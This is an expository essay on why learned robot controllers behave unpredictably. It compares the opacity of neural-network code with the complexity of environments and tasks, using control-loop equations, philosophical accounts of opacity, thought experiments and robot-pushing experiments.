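# Why learned robot controllers are unpredictable: opaque code, or complex environments and tasks

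## What a learned robot controller is and what makes behaviour unpredictable

A robot controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. Engineers write some controllers by hand. In a learned controller, the numbers that determine how the program responds (its parameters) come from training on data or from trial and error. Learned controllers now run package-sorting robots in warehouses, legged robots and some self-driving cars, and these machines occasionally do things their builders did not expect.

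People explain the unpredictability of learned robot controllers in two ways. One explanation is that the program is opaque. A trained neural network is a very long list of numbers, and a person cannot tell from reading them why the robot does what it does. The other is that the robot's environment and task are complex. Floors get wet and people step out from behind shelves, so a robot working there would be hard to predict even if its program were perfectly readable. Both explanations may be partly right. Telling them apart requires saying precisely what a controller does and what it means to predict a robot's behaviour.

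### The control loop

Robots work in a cycle. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, calls it See-Think-Act. Sensors collect data, and software uses the data to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, then picks the next movement. The motors carry out the movement. Engineers call this a closed loop because each movement changes what the sensors pick up next. In a four-rotor drone, the parts of the loop run at different speeds: object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, a 3D map updates perhaps twice a second, a planner produces a new path ten times a second, and the flight controller adjusts the motors around 200 times a second. In some newer robots, a single neural network covers most of the chain from camera image to movement.

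Control theorists compress all this into two lines:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

Here t counts time steps, and the letters mean the following.

- x is the state: everything about the robot and its surroundings that matters for what happens next, such as positions, speeds, joint angles and the box on the shelf.
- u is the command to the motors.
- w is the disturbance, any outside influence that the controller does not choose: a push, a slippery floor, a person's movement.
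- y is the sensor reading, which gives a partial and noisy picture of the state.
- π is the controller. Researchers also call it a policy when it is learned.
- f is the physics, the rule by which state, command and disturbance together produce the next state.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a paper on drone flight, uses the first line in this form and adds the condition that the state, command and disturbance together determine the next state uniquely. The difficulty in predicting behaviour is therefore knowing what to put into the equation.

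It is easy to overlook that sensors may not capture the full state. A camera, for example, does not show what is behind a door. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, assumes for simplicity that the controller can measure the state directly, apart from some noise. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024), a paper on crewless boats, writes the sensor reading as y(t) = h(x(t)) + noise, where x is the state and h represents what the instruments can pick up.

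*SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on building controllers with verified properties, uses the word "scenario" for a starting state plus a full list of disturbances. Given a scenario, the equations yield every later state. A complete forecast therefore needs the starting state, the disturbances (including sensor noise), the physics f and the controller π, and only π is the program. Engineers usually know f only in part. Brunke and colleagues point out that engineers may not know how weight is distributed in a box the robot is carrying, or what nearby people and machines will do.

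Because the loop is closed, an error in a forecast carries into later steps. A slightly wrong guess about the floor gives a slightly wrong position, which leads to a different sensor reading and then a different command. At 200 commands a second, this cycle repeats 12,000 times a minute. Feedback can also shrink errors, which is why engineers use it. A controller that pushes a tilting robot back upright removes small errors, so the robot's posture a minute from now may be quite easy to predict. Whether errors grow or shrink depends on the controller and the situation together.

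### How a controller learns, and when it stops

In imitation learning, a person shows the robot what to do, for example by performing the action in front of cameras or motion sensors. Training then adjusts the controller's parameters until it reproduces what the demonstrator did in the recorded situations. The simplest version is called behavioural cloning. According to *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, it lets the designer avoid defining a reward and the robot avoid some risky experiments. Developers increasingly use it for robot foundation models, which are large controllers meant to work across many tasks and sometimes many robot bodies.

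Reinforcement learning does without the demonstrator. The controller tries actions, a formula that the designer chose scores the results, and training shifts the parameters towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(t) ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t, γ is a factor (usually a little below 1) that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many runs. Most of the trial and error happens in simulation, and what works there does not always carry over to a real machine, as Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI for robotics?*, stress. They add that the method depends on a designer who knows how to define a good reward. Teams often combine the two methods, with demonstrations first to narrow the search and reinforcement afterwards.

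Once the robot is in use, its makers can either freeze the controller, so that its parameters no longer change, or let it go on learning. Control engineers faced the same choice long before neural networks. In robust control, the designer looks for one controller that can handle every disturbance up to a stated size, then leaves that controller unchanged. In adaptive control, the parameters keep changing to suit current conditions. Brunke and colleagues warn that adaptive methods tend to fit the latest observations too closely, with no general guarantee that the parameters ever settle on the true values. A frozen controller is much easier to predict, because an engineer can copy it, feed the copy any sensor reading and record the command it outputs, and the result will still hold next month. If the controller goes on learning, π itself changes, so a test describes the controller only as it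 was at the time.

### Four questions about any prediction

Unpredictability here means the error that remains when a given person, with given information, forecasts a stated feature of the robot's behaviour. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a mathematical version: the average error of the best forecasting method in a family of methods that fit within set limits on data and computing power. A better method or looser limits can lower the unpredictability without any change to the robot.

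Calling a robot unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless we say who is predicting, from what information, how far ahead, and which feature of its behaviour. That feature could be the exact path, the outcome of one run, the failure rate over many runs, or a limit that the robot never exceeds.

How predictable warehouse robots are depends on the forecaster. In *DeepFleet* (2025), engineers at Amazon Robotics trained four neural networks to forecast the movements of the company's robots, which carry shelves and packages across large floors. The networks do not steer the robots. The engineers tested 60-second forecasts on seven days of movements on seven floors that were kept out of the training data. The best network's predicted paths were on average 8.68 metres from the true ones, even after the scoring method aligned the two in time as favourably as possible. The same network forecast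 the share of travel time that robots lose to each other's traffic with an error of only 3.4%. Another network, nine times as large, had errors of 25 metres for paths and 187% for delays. The four networks differed in size and training data, so the results are not a clean comparison of designs.

An observer can predict some things about a single robot carrying a shelf across such a floor much better than others. Its exact path over the next minute is hard to predict because it depends on what dozens of other robots do and which orders come in. Whether it will reach its workstation on this trip is easier to predict, and its failure rate over a month is easier still, provided that the month resembles the last one. The limits on its movement are highly predictable. The engineers model the floor as a network of points joined by permitted moves, and the robot travels only between neighbouring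 points along those moves. Anyone with the floor plan can therefore predict that it will not cut diagonally through a block of stored shelves, as long as its navigation and brakes work.

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three kinds of limit: those that hold at every step, those that hold with a stated probability, and those that the designer merely encourages by penalising violations during training. Only the first kind supports a forecast that the robot will never cross the limit, and then only under the conditions that the designer assumed.

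### Unreliability, randomness and surprise

A robot that often fails is unreliable, but it can still be predictable, and a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an overall success rate of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, and for each of these a simple formula with one variable predicts quite well which trips will fail. Two more require both variables. The last two show no pattern that a simple formula can capture. The owner of the first car can keep it off winding roads, but the owner of one of the last two has no such simple rule for avoiding failures.

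Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction for software agents and measure part of it. They run each task several times, take its success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, even though both succeed half the time. Their results are for programs that act on computers, but the same formula applies to robots.

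Reliability and predictability are easily confused. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) names reliability as a core need of robotics because people must be able to predict a robot, and then points out that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. If those mistakes are independent of each other, their daily total is fairly predictable. It will be between 80 and 120 on about 95% of days, which is good enough for planning repairs. But people in a hospital want to predict which movement will go wrong, and the error rate is not enough for that.

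Randomness is also distinct from unpredictability. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) defines a process as non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs. Training is non-deterministic in this sense, since two runs of the same training code can produce different models. A finished model generally gives the same output for the same input, although some controllers draw random numbers while they run. Even when a frozen controller involves no chance, the robot it steers can be hard to predict, because its sensor readings are never quite the same twice. Random processes, in turn, can be predictable over many trials. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast of one toss still has an average squared error of 0.21, but the share of heads in ten thousand tosses will be very close to 70%.

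Surprise is a poor measure of a robot's unpredictability, because how predictable a system feels can differ from how well people predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 people predicted what a program that labels the sentiment of texts would do, and rated how predictable they found it. Adding explanations changed the ratings but not the accuracy of the predictions. Making the program more random lowered accuracy without changing the ratings. People who rated the program as more predictable did tend to predict it better. Labelling texts is also very different from watching a machine move, so the study is limited evidence about robots. Still, it is a reason to measure predictions directly instead of asking people whether a robot surprises them.

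### The design-time knowledge gap

In 2020 Mihály Héder, a philosopher of technology, called the makers' problem the "design-time knowledge gap". He started from the familiar puzzle in which a self-driving car must hit one person or another, and the public votes on which. Such puzzles assume that somebody knows the situation and its possible outcomes. A human driver decides on the spot, but the engineers of a driverless car have to decide everything beforehand, for situations they can only partly foresee. Héder attributed the gap to the opacity of both the surrounding environment and the system itself, and his article focuses on the system.

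In the control loop's notation, the starting state, the disturbances w and much of the physics f represent the environment, and π is the unreadable program. This matches Héder's division only loosely, because he counts processor heat and even a car's paint colour among the opacities of the system, and neither involves unreadable code. But with the notation we can ask more precisely how much of engineers' forecasting error would disappear if they could read π easily, and how much would remain because they still did not know f and w.

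The best safety rules depend on where most of the error comes from. If it comes from the unreadable program, a legal duty to explain how a controller works should make robots safer. If it comes from the environment and the task, such a duty could keep useful robots off the market without preventing many accidents. In that case, lawmakers would do better to require tests, hard limits and restrictions on where a robot may work.

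## Opacity: what cannot be read from a learned controller

A controller can be opaque to one person and clear to another who has better access or more training. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) defines opacity as people's inability to understand key facts about a system from the information they have or could in principle get.

### Kinds of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of learning programs to three sources, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists as secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. For a robot arm, secrecy means that the manufacturer will not release the program, which a contract or a court order could change. Technical illiteracy means that the arm's owner has the program but cannot read code, and the owner can hire somebody who does. Scale is harder to overcome, and it is what people mean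 when they say that nobody can read a learned controller. The arm's controller might be a neural network with ten million weights, the parameters that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Even if the manufacturer publishes all ten million and an expert goes through them, the expert still cannot say why the arm reached for the cup on the left.

In an influential definition from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the elements that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person, being human, could never know them all. Most simulations run through too many steps for any person or team to follow, so they are essentially opaque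 even if people wrote every line of the code. A hand-written flight controller that performs millions of operations a minute would probably count too. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, add that philosophers often leave it vague which elements are relevant. The definition therefore cannot by itself explain why a learned controller should be harder to predict than a written one. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that accounts like this one attribute opacity to some limit of the person, but that certain opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from any such limit.

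Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what a network computes, from learning opacity, which is not knowing how it came to compute it. If a kitchen robot avoids hot pans, prediction opacity means nobody knows whether it goes by the steam, the colour or the place on the stove. Learning opacity means nobody understands how training moved the weights from their starting values to their final ones.

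Learning opacity persists even though engineers have the learning rule and the data, and can record every weight at every step. They often cannot predict, even roughly, what a change in the set-up will do. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment that compared two ways of drawing the random starting weights, which differed in a single parameter. The network learned its task with one and failed to learn at all with the other. In another experiment, researchers altered one training picture too slightly for the eye to notice, and the trained network changed its answers on 16 of 30 test pictures. Both experiments used image classifiers, so they do not show how large such effects are in robots.

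This matters a great deal to a manufacturer about to retrain a controller, because months of experience with the old version may not carry over to the new one. It matters much less to someone forecasting what a frozen controller will do, because the forecaster needs to know what the weights do now, regardless of how training produced them.

### Complete detail without a summary

Engineers can inspect a neural network more thoroughly than almost any other machine. They can print every weight and, once the weights are fixed, compute the network's exact output for any sensor reading, so it is a little odd to call it a black box.

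Engineers lack a short statement of what a learned controller does across many readings. A thermostat's rule is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and otherwise leave it alone, which covers every possible temperature. A network might instead steer by a small camera picture of 64 by 64 dots, each in one of 256 shades of grey. The number of possible pictures has 9,865 digits. An engineer can work out the command for any one picture, but nobody can go through them all, and the weights do not include a sentence such as "slow down whenever a person is within two metres". Even if the robot does behave that way, the engineer has to discover it. In the notation of the control loop, it is easy to compute π(y) for one reading y, but hard to establish something about π(y) for every y in a very large set.

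Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already had words for these properties, but engineers who look for patterns in a network's weights may not have words for what they find.

Many predictions about robots are summaries of this kind. Whether a delivery robot will ever drive at a person depends on how it responds to an enormous number of camera images, most of which nobody has seen. So opacity and prediction are connected, though less strongly than people often assume.

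### From "opaque" to "unpredictable"

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) states the connection cautiously: opacity "can make systems unpredictable for users". It may also lower their trust, weaken their control, and make it negligent to use a system whose unpredictability could foreseeably do harm. Without the cautious "can", the claim becomes an argument in three steps:

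1. Nobody can tell from a learned controller's internals why it gives the commands it gives.
2. Anyone who cannot tell why a controller gives its commands cannot foresee what it will command in a new situation.
3. Anyone who cannot foresee the commands cannot foresee what the robot will do.

If all three premises are true, it would follow that nobody can foresee what a robot with a learned controller will do. But a robot can be hard to predict for several reasons at once, so the premises do not support the further claim, which people who argue this way usually want to make, that a readable controller would make the robot predictable.

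The claim about internals is true of most large networks, although researchers have techniques for partly explaining them. The argument goes too far when it infers unpredictable behaviour from unpredictable commands. If a mechanical governor keeps a cart below walking pace, anyone can predict that the cart will stay below that speed without predicting a single command. The argument depends mostly on the inference that someone who doesn't understand a controller can't predict its commands.

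### Four cases

The thermostat, which is both readable and predictable, seems to support the argument, but reading its rule lets us predict only part of its behavior. Given a strong enough heater, anyone who knows the rule can predict that the room will stay near 20 degrees, but not when the heating will come on next Tuesday, because that depends on the weather and on whether someone leaves a window open. We call thermostats predictable largely because we care about the temperature, which the feedback holds steady, and rarely about when the heating switches on or off.

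A robot vacuum cleaner might have a three-line program: drive forward; on hitting something, back up a little and turn 100 degrees to the right; start again. These rules take a minute to learn. But if the robot is in a living room full of party guests, nobody can predict where it will be in ten minutes, because it turns whenever it hits a foot, and each turn affects all the later ones. Studying the program for longer would not help, because the reader already understands all of it. The program does support some other predictions, for example that after its next bump, the robot will turn to the right.

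Even the output of a known formula can be hard to predict in this way. Stein and Raidl give the example of an equation biologists use for population growth, x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n)). If x starts at 0.51, its value after ten steps is about 0.53. If it starts at 0.52, the value is about 0.996. Someone who knows the equation but can measure the starting value only to the nearest hundredth has little hope of forecasting the tenth step.

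*The black box problem revisited* (Brożek, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite case, an imaginary learned program that is extremely complex but only adds two whole numbers between 1 and 100. People have used it several million times, and it has always been right. Nobody can tell from its weights how it adds, but everyone can predict its next answer. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers, so a doubtful user could try every one. The user can also briefly summarize what the program does ("it adds") from its answers alone.

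Brożek and colleagues use the adder in a larger argument about software that helps to decide legal cases. People who complain of a "black box", they say, are mixing up four problems:

- Opacity: we do not know exactly how the program reached its result.
- Strangeness: we explain other people's decisions by their beliefs and desires, and a program that makes decisions does not fit that habit.
- Unpredictability: we dislike unexpected results, yet we use machine learning precisely because it finds things that people would miss.
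- Justification: we expect legal decisions to come with reasons. Brożek and colleagues reply that a system could construct the reasons afterwards, much as human judges often do.

Brożek and colleagues conclude that opacity is not a genuine problem, because we know even less about how a judge's mind works and still accept judges' decisions. Something opaque can be fairly predictable, as people are, but we predict other people from a lifetime among them, and most of their mistakes are of familiar kinds. We have much less experience of neural networks. Brożek and colleagues also say that we at least know how the algorithms work, but Stein and Raidl show that engineers can know a learning rule completely and still not anticipate what it will produce. By "unpredictability", Brożek and colleagues mean surprise, not forecasting error.

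A robot controlled by a large neural network might carry plates through a busy restaurant kitchen and, one evening, fail to slow down for a new cook and run into him. The owner blames the network's opacity, and she may be right. Perhaps everyone in the training pictures wore a white apron, so the network learned to slow down for white cloth, and the new cook wears black. Somebody might have noticed such a rule in a readable program. But the cook may instead have stepped out from behind the fridge door a moment before the collision. In that case, any controller would have hit him, and nobody could have forecast it the day before.

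If the owner replaced the network with a readable program that gave the same command for every sensor reading, the robot would, in the same circumstances, do what it did before. Its engineers might now foresee the trouble with black aprons, but they would be no better at predicting when a cook will step out from behind the fridge.

The vacuum cleaner shows that opacity is not necessary for unpredictability, and the adder shows that it is not sufficient. The argument therefore fails as a general rule, and readable programs will not always make robots predictable. Opacity may still matter in many cases, just as smoking causes a great deal of lung cancer despite being neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In the kitchen, opacity may well add to the forecasting error, but only measurement can show how much.

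### Turing's unpredictable program

Programs that involve no learning can also be opaque. In 1950 Alan Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

People who saw only the program's replies could not predict it at all. In Burrell's terms, it was opaque to them because of secrecy. Turing could have worked out any reply by following his own instructions, and an engineer with a copy of a frozen neural network can likewise work out the network's outputs. Opacity from secrecy therefore hinders prediction more than opacity from scale alone.

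Even when we can read a program's instructions, doing the whole computation may be the quickest way to get the answer. Turing thought it a fallacy to assume that a person who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect, or had done it carelessly.

Hand-written programs also get harder to read as they grow. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, suggests that 200 logical rules might be clearer than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, then asks whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent.

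### Tested and untested situations

Defenders of the opacity explanation can fairly reply that nobody needs to read the adder, because somebody can test it completely. At two seconds a pair, testing all 10,000 pairs takes less than six hours. At the same speed, trying every sixteen-figure number on Turing's program would take roughly 600 million years, and a robot with a camera has vastly more possible inputs than that. Almost every situation the robot meets is untested, so its makers have to extrapolate. In a 2009 work quoted by MIRI, Nusser writes that people in safety-related fields distrust even very accurate neural networks, because it is not feasible to prove that they will perform well on every possible combination of inputs.

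A readable mechanism gives us a reason to extrapolate from tests. If we have read the thermostat's rule and tested it at 17 and 18 degrees, we know what it will do at 17.3, because the rule treats all temperatures below 19 alike. An opaque controller that has passed the same two tests will probably do the same at 17.3, since networks, unlike Turing's program, usually respond to similar readings with similar commands. But there can be exceptions, and we cannot find them by reading the weights. Even after a year of faultless tests among white aprons, the restaurant owner would know very little about how the controller would behave around black ones.

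This reply supports a weaker version of the argument. A person who cannot read a controller lacks one good reason to trust forecasts of how it will behave in untested situations. How much that matters depends on what other reasons there are.

If the situations in use resemble those in the tests, a controller's track record in the tests supports a forecast of its failure rate, whatever is going on inside it. Philosophers have developed this idea as computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time, and looks for evidence of reliability outside the algorithm, in formal methods, performance measures, the builders' expertise and their research culture. For a robot, "true outputs" would have to mean something like safe and successful actions.

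A track record gives a failure rate, which is little help to a cook or to people in a hospital who want to know which movement will go wrong. Track records also lose much of their value under distribution shift, when a robot meets situations unlike those it was trained on. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* argues that a track record can settle whether people should rely on their own judgement or a system's only when one is demonstrably more reliable, and that such cases are rare and hard to establish.

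Engineers can also test a copy of a frozen controller on unusual situations before the robot meets them, but only on situations they think of. The restaurant's supplier, for example, could have shown the network pictures of cooks in black aprons.

Reading the program has a similar weakness. According to a 1993 work by Fox, quoted by MIRI, formal design techniques are only as good as the designers' ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of use. A reader may see no harm in a rule about white cloth until they imagine a cook in black. The words "white cloth" may at least prompt the reader to imagine such a cook, which a list of ten million weights will not do.

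The case for readable controllers is therefore strongest where there are more possible situations than anyone can list. In a sealed factory cell where a robot handles a few dozen parts in fixed positions, engineers can test nearly everything, so they lose little by being unable to read the controller. Testing covers much less of what can happen in a kitchen, and reading the controller there might reveal problems in advance that the tests missed. But even a perfectly readable controller would show only what the robot will do in a given situation, and engineers would still have to guess which situations will arise.

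## Environment and task: what designers cannot know in advance

The best-known argument for attributing complex behaviour to the environment comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he describes an ant crossing a beach. It climbs a steep ridge of sand at an angle, goes round a pebble and gets home by a winding route. Simon says a friend who saw the route drawn on paper might take it for the track of a skier, or of a boat sailing upwind between islands. He proposes that the ant is quite a simple system, and that its route is irregular and hard to describe largely because the beach is complex.

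Simon calls this an empirical hypothesis. We would test it by checking whether a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round obstacles, account for what the ant does. He adds that the truth of the hypothesis does not depend on how complicated the ant is inside. An ant's cells are very complicated, but they may hardly affect its route. Similarly, two or three rules might predict a robot's behaviour well even if its network has ten million unreadable weights.

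A complex path can still be predictable. Anyone who knew the ant's rules and had an accurate map of the beach could draw the path in advance. Robot designers have no such map of the environments their robots will work in, which is part of what Héder called the design-time knowledge gap.

Simon says human behaviour mostly reflects the environment to the extent that the thinker is well adapted to it. Otherwise, it shows the thinker's own limits. If a kitchen robot slows down for every cook, its movements mostly reflect where the cooks are. If it fails to slow down for a cook in a black apron, we learn something about its network. Simon's comparison with the ant therefore explains a robot's ordinary behaviour better than its accidents.

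### Simple machines and surprised observers

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines. The simplest has one sensor connected to one motor, and nothing in its wiring makes it turn. It drives straight ahead, faster in brighter light. But friction makes it curve one way and then the other "without apparent good reason", as Braitenberg wrote in a passage quoted by the online simulation *Braitenberg Vehicle #1*.

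Braitenberg's next vehicles have two sensors and two motors. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away from a light, but if the wires cross, it turns towards the light and speeds up. Braitenberg joked that people would call the vehicle with uncrossed wires a coward and the other one aggressive. He thought that people who work out a mechanism from its behaviour tend to overestimate how complex the mechanism is.

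These thought experiments are mainly about observers who cannot see the wiring, but a robot's engineers can see it. According to *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, notes for a robotics course at Brown University, even someone who has the whole program finds it hard to explain how it produces the behaviour, because simple programs can behave in very complex ways in a complex environment.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, trace surprise to the gap between the language engineers use to design a robot and the language they use to describe its behaviour. Engineers design the robot in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, but describe what it does in terms such as "avoids walls" or "collects rubbish". They are surprised when they know the design completely but still cannot see how it leads to the behaviour.

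Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who builds two robots for the same company. One is a mail cart that follows lines painted on the floor and behaves as the engineer expects. The other collects rubbish at night. Its controller comes from an evolutionary algorithm, which varies many candidate controllers and keeps the ones that do best. The robot picks up 72% of the rubbish it finds, but its strange routes amaze the engineer, who can only partly explain them.

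This comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Only the evolved robot is surprising, but the cause could be its opaque code or its different task. The engineer painted the mail cart's route on the floor, whereas nobody knows where tomorrow's drink cans will lie, so even a hand-written rubbish collector would take routes that nobody foresaw.

### How the world spoils a forecast

The environment makes a robot's behavior hard to predict for several reasons. The simplest is that it can contain disturbances nobody knows about in advance. The designers of a robot that carries linen through a hospital may know how often the floors are wet, but they do not know that a cleaner will mop the east corridor at three o'clock next Tuesday.

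Partial sensing can make a robot's behavior hard to predict even when the disturbance is already present. If a wet floor and a dry floor look the same to the robot's camera, any program that relies on the camera alone will give the same command on both, and the robot will slide further on the wet one. A nurse who sees the puddle may predict the skid better than an engineer who has the program and the camera feed. The Brown course notes describe a programmer who wants a robot to move at a certain speed but can only set its motor's voltage. The actual speed also depends on friction, the load and the slope, and the robot cannot sense many of these influences.

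People add a further difficulty because they react to the robot. Héder imagines a driverless car heading for a pedestrian who still has time to jump. The car can swerve left or right, but the pedestrian may jump the same way. The disturbance w in the control loop therefore depends on the robot's earlier commands. Engineers cannot rely on replaying a recording of a crowd to test a new controller, because the crowd would have moved differently around a different robot. Some people may also try to mislead the robot, for example by putting stickers on road signs.

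Rare situations are hard to foresee because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose a delivery robot can meet 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each kind occurs independently on one trip in 100,000. About one trip in 100 will then involve something unusual. After 10,000 test trips, the engineers will have seen only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, so roughly nine out of ten unusual situations the robot meets later will be new to them. They can estimate quite well how often something unusual will happen, but usually not what it will be.

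Longer tasks are also harder to forecast. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) identifies compounding errors as one of the main problems for learned robots in use. It treats a long task as a sequence of behaviours, and proposes that the robot's planner should estimate and maximise the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. If clearing a table takes 100 movements and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot clears the table only 37% of the time. The best forecast has an average squared error of about 0.01 for a single movement and 0.23 for the whole table. With 500 movements the chance of success falls below 1%, so it is easy to predict that the robot will fail, though not at which movement.

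Real movements are not independent. A badly placed plate makes the next one harder to stack, while a robot that detects it has dropped a fork can pick it up again. So the true figure for a long task may be better or worse than the result of this multiplication.

### The same push, two thousand times

Contact is hard to predict even in a laboratory with no people in the way. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* (Yu, Bauza and colleagues, 2016), an industrial robot arm used a steel rod to push steel blocks across ABS and Delrin (both hard plastics), plywood, and rubbery polyurethane. The arm's position was accurate to 0.1 mm, and cameras tracked the block to within 0.5 mm.

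In one experiment, the arm repeated the same push 2,000 times on each surface. The rod touched a square block, 9 cm wide, halfway between the middle and the end of one side, and moved 15 cm in a straight line at 2 cm a second. The standard deviation of the block's final position ranged from 3.4 mm on Delrin to 11.7 mm on polyurethane, or about 5% to 12.5% of the average distance the block moved. The final positions also did not form a bell curve around one average, and on ABS they fell into at least three clusters.

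The arm followed a fixed path without reacting to the block, so no learned controller was involved, and opacity cannot explain any of the variation.

Engineers can also be wrong about the average outcome. Yu and colleagues compared their results with the predictions of a simulator based on a standard model of pushing. The simulator was off by about 6 mm from the block's average final position on plywood and about 47 mm on Delrin, even though Delrin gave the most repeatable results of the four surfaces. Most of the error on Delrin came from using the wrong physics, and a few trial pushes would have removed much of it. In related experiments, *A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing* (2017) found that 100 sample pushes were enough to train a model that beat the standard formulas on average, and that more than 1,000 samples brought little further improvement. Some pushes also had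 more variable outcomes than others.

*Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, cites the repeated pushes as evidence that pushing is partly random, because pushes that are identical to within the precision of the robot's sensors and motors end differently. However, Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, found that much of the variation came from the direction of the push across the surface. After each push, the arm dragged the block back to roughly the middle of the surface but left it facing a different way, so the next push was the same relative to the block but went in a different direction. Friction can depend on direction; wood, for example, may be more slippery along the grain than across it.

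Ma and Rodriguez fitted a curve that predicts the result of a push from the block's starting orientation. The table compares the original variation with the error that remained after the curve's prediction. Positions are measured along the axis on which they varied most.

| Surface | Variation in position | Error with orientation known | Variation in rotation | Error with orientation known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
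| Delrin | 3.21 mm | 1.61 mm | 1.28° | 1.28° |
| ABS | 5.31 mm | 3.21 mm | 3.21° | 2.99° |
| Plywood | 8.57 mm | 3.39 mm | 4.74° | 2.07° |
| Polyurethane | 11.39 mm | 1.56 mm | 4.53° | 1.14° |

On polyurethane, knowing the orientation reduced the error in position by 86%. On the two hard plastics, it hardly improved predictions of rotation, probably because the surfaces wore down during the experiment. Yu and colleagues had found that 100 passes of a block over new Delrin reduced the surface's friction by 22%. Ma and Rodriguez report no test of their curves on new pushes, where the improvement may be smaller. But much of the apparent randomness came from missing information about the starting state. Adding that information made the robot more predictable without anyone changing or reading its program.

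### When small differences grow

Missing information matters most when small errors grow. If an error starts at size δ and grows at a steady rate λ per step, its size after t steps is about δe^(λt). A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The population equation x → 4x(1 − x) shows how short this horizon can be. If we write x as sin²θ, the next value is sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. If we know the starting value to within one millionth, the error grows to the size of the whole range, from 0 to 1, after about ln(1,000,000)/ln 2 ≈ 20 steps, and the forecast is then no better than a guess.

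Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten steps. If errors in a robot's position on a crowded floor doubled every second, a tracking system accurate to 1 mm would allow forecasts to within a metre for about ten seconds, and one accurate to 0.001 mm would allow them for about twenty. The formula assumes steady growth, but real errors often grow in jumps. For example, a millimetre's difference in a robot's path can determine whether it clips a table leg, which may turn it aside.

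Some features of such a system are still easy to predict. In the population equation, x always stays between 0 and 1, and from almost any starting value it spends about a fifth of its steps below 0.1. The equation contains no disturbances, so unpredictability does not require a complex environment.

### Feedback against disturbances

The main objection to blaming the environment is that engineers have long built machines that work well in conditions nobody can forecast. They do it with feedback. Suppose a robot is supposed to follow a line, and x is its distance from the line in centimetres. At each step it corrects half of the distance, and some unknown disturbance w pushes it sideways:

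x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t)

All we know about w is that it never exceeds 1 cm in either direction. If the robot starts 16 cm from the line, it is at most 8 + 1 = 9 cm away after one step, 5.5 cm after two and 3.75 cm after three. In general, if W is the largest possible disturbance, the distance after t steps is at most

0.5^t |x(0)| + W(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

The first term shrinks towards zero and the sum in brackets never exceeds 2, so the deviation settles within 2W, here 2 cm. This holds even if the push at every step is the worst possible. We can therefore predict that the robot will stay close to the line, although we cannot predict any single push or the robot's exact position within its 4 cm band.

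Without the correction, the equation would be x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), and after 100 steps the same pushes could leave the robot a metre further from the line. With feedback, an error in our estimate of x halves at every step, whereas in the population equation it doubles, so the robot's motion has no prediction horizon of the kind described above.

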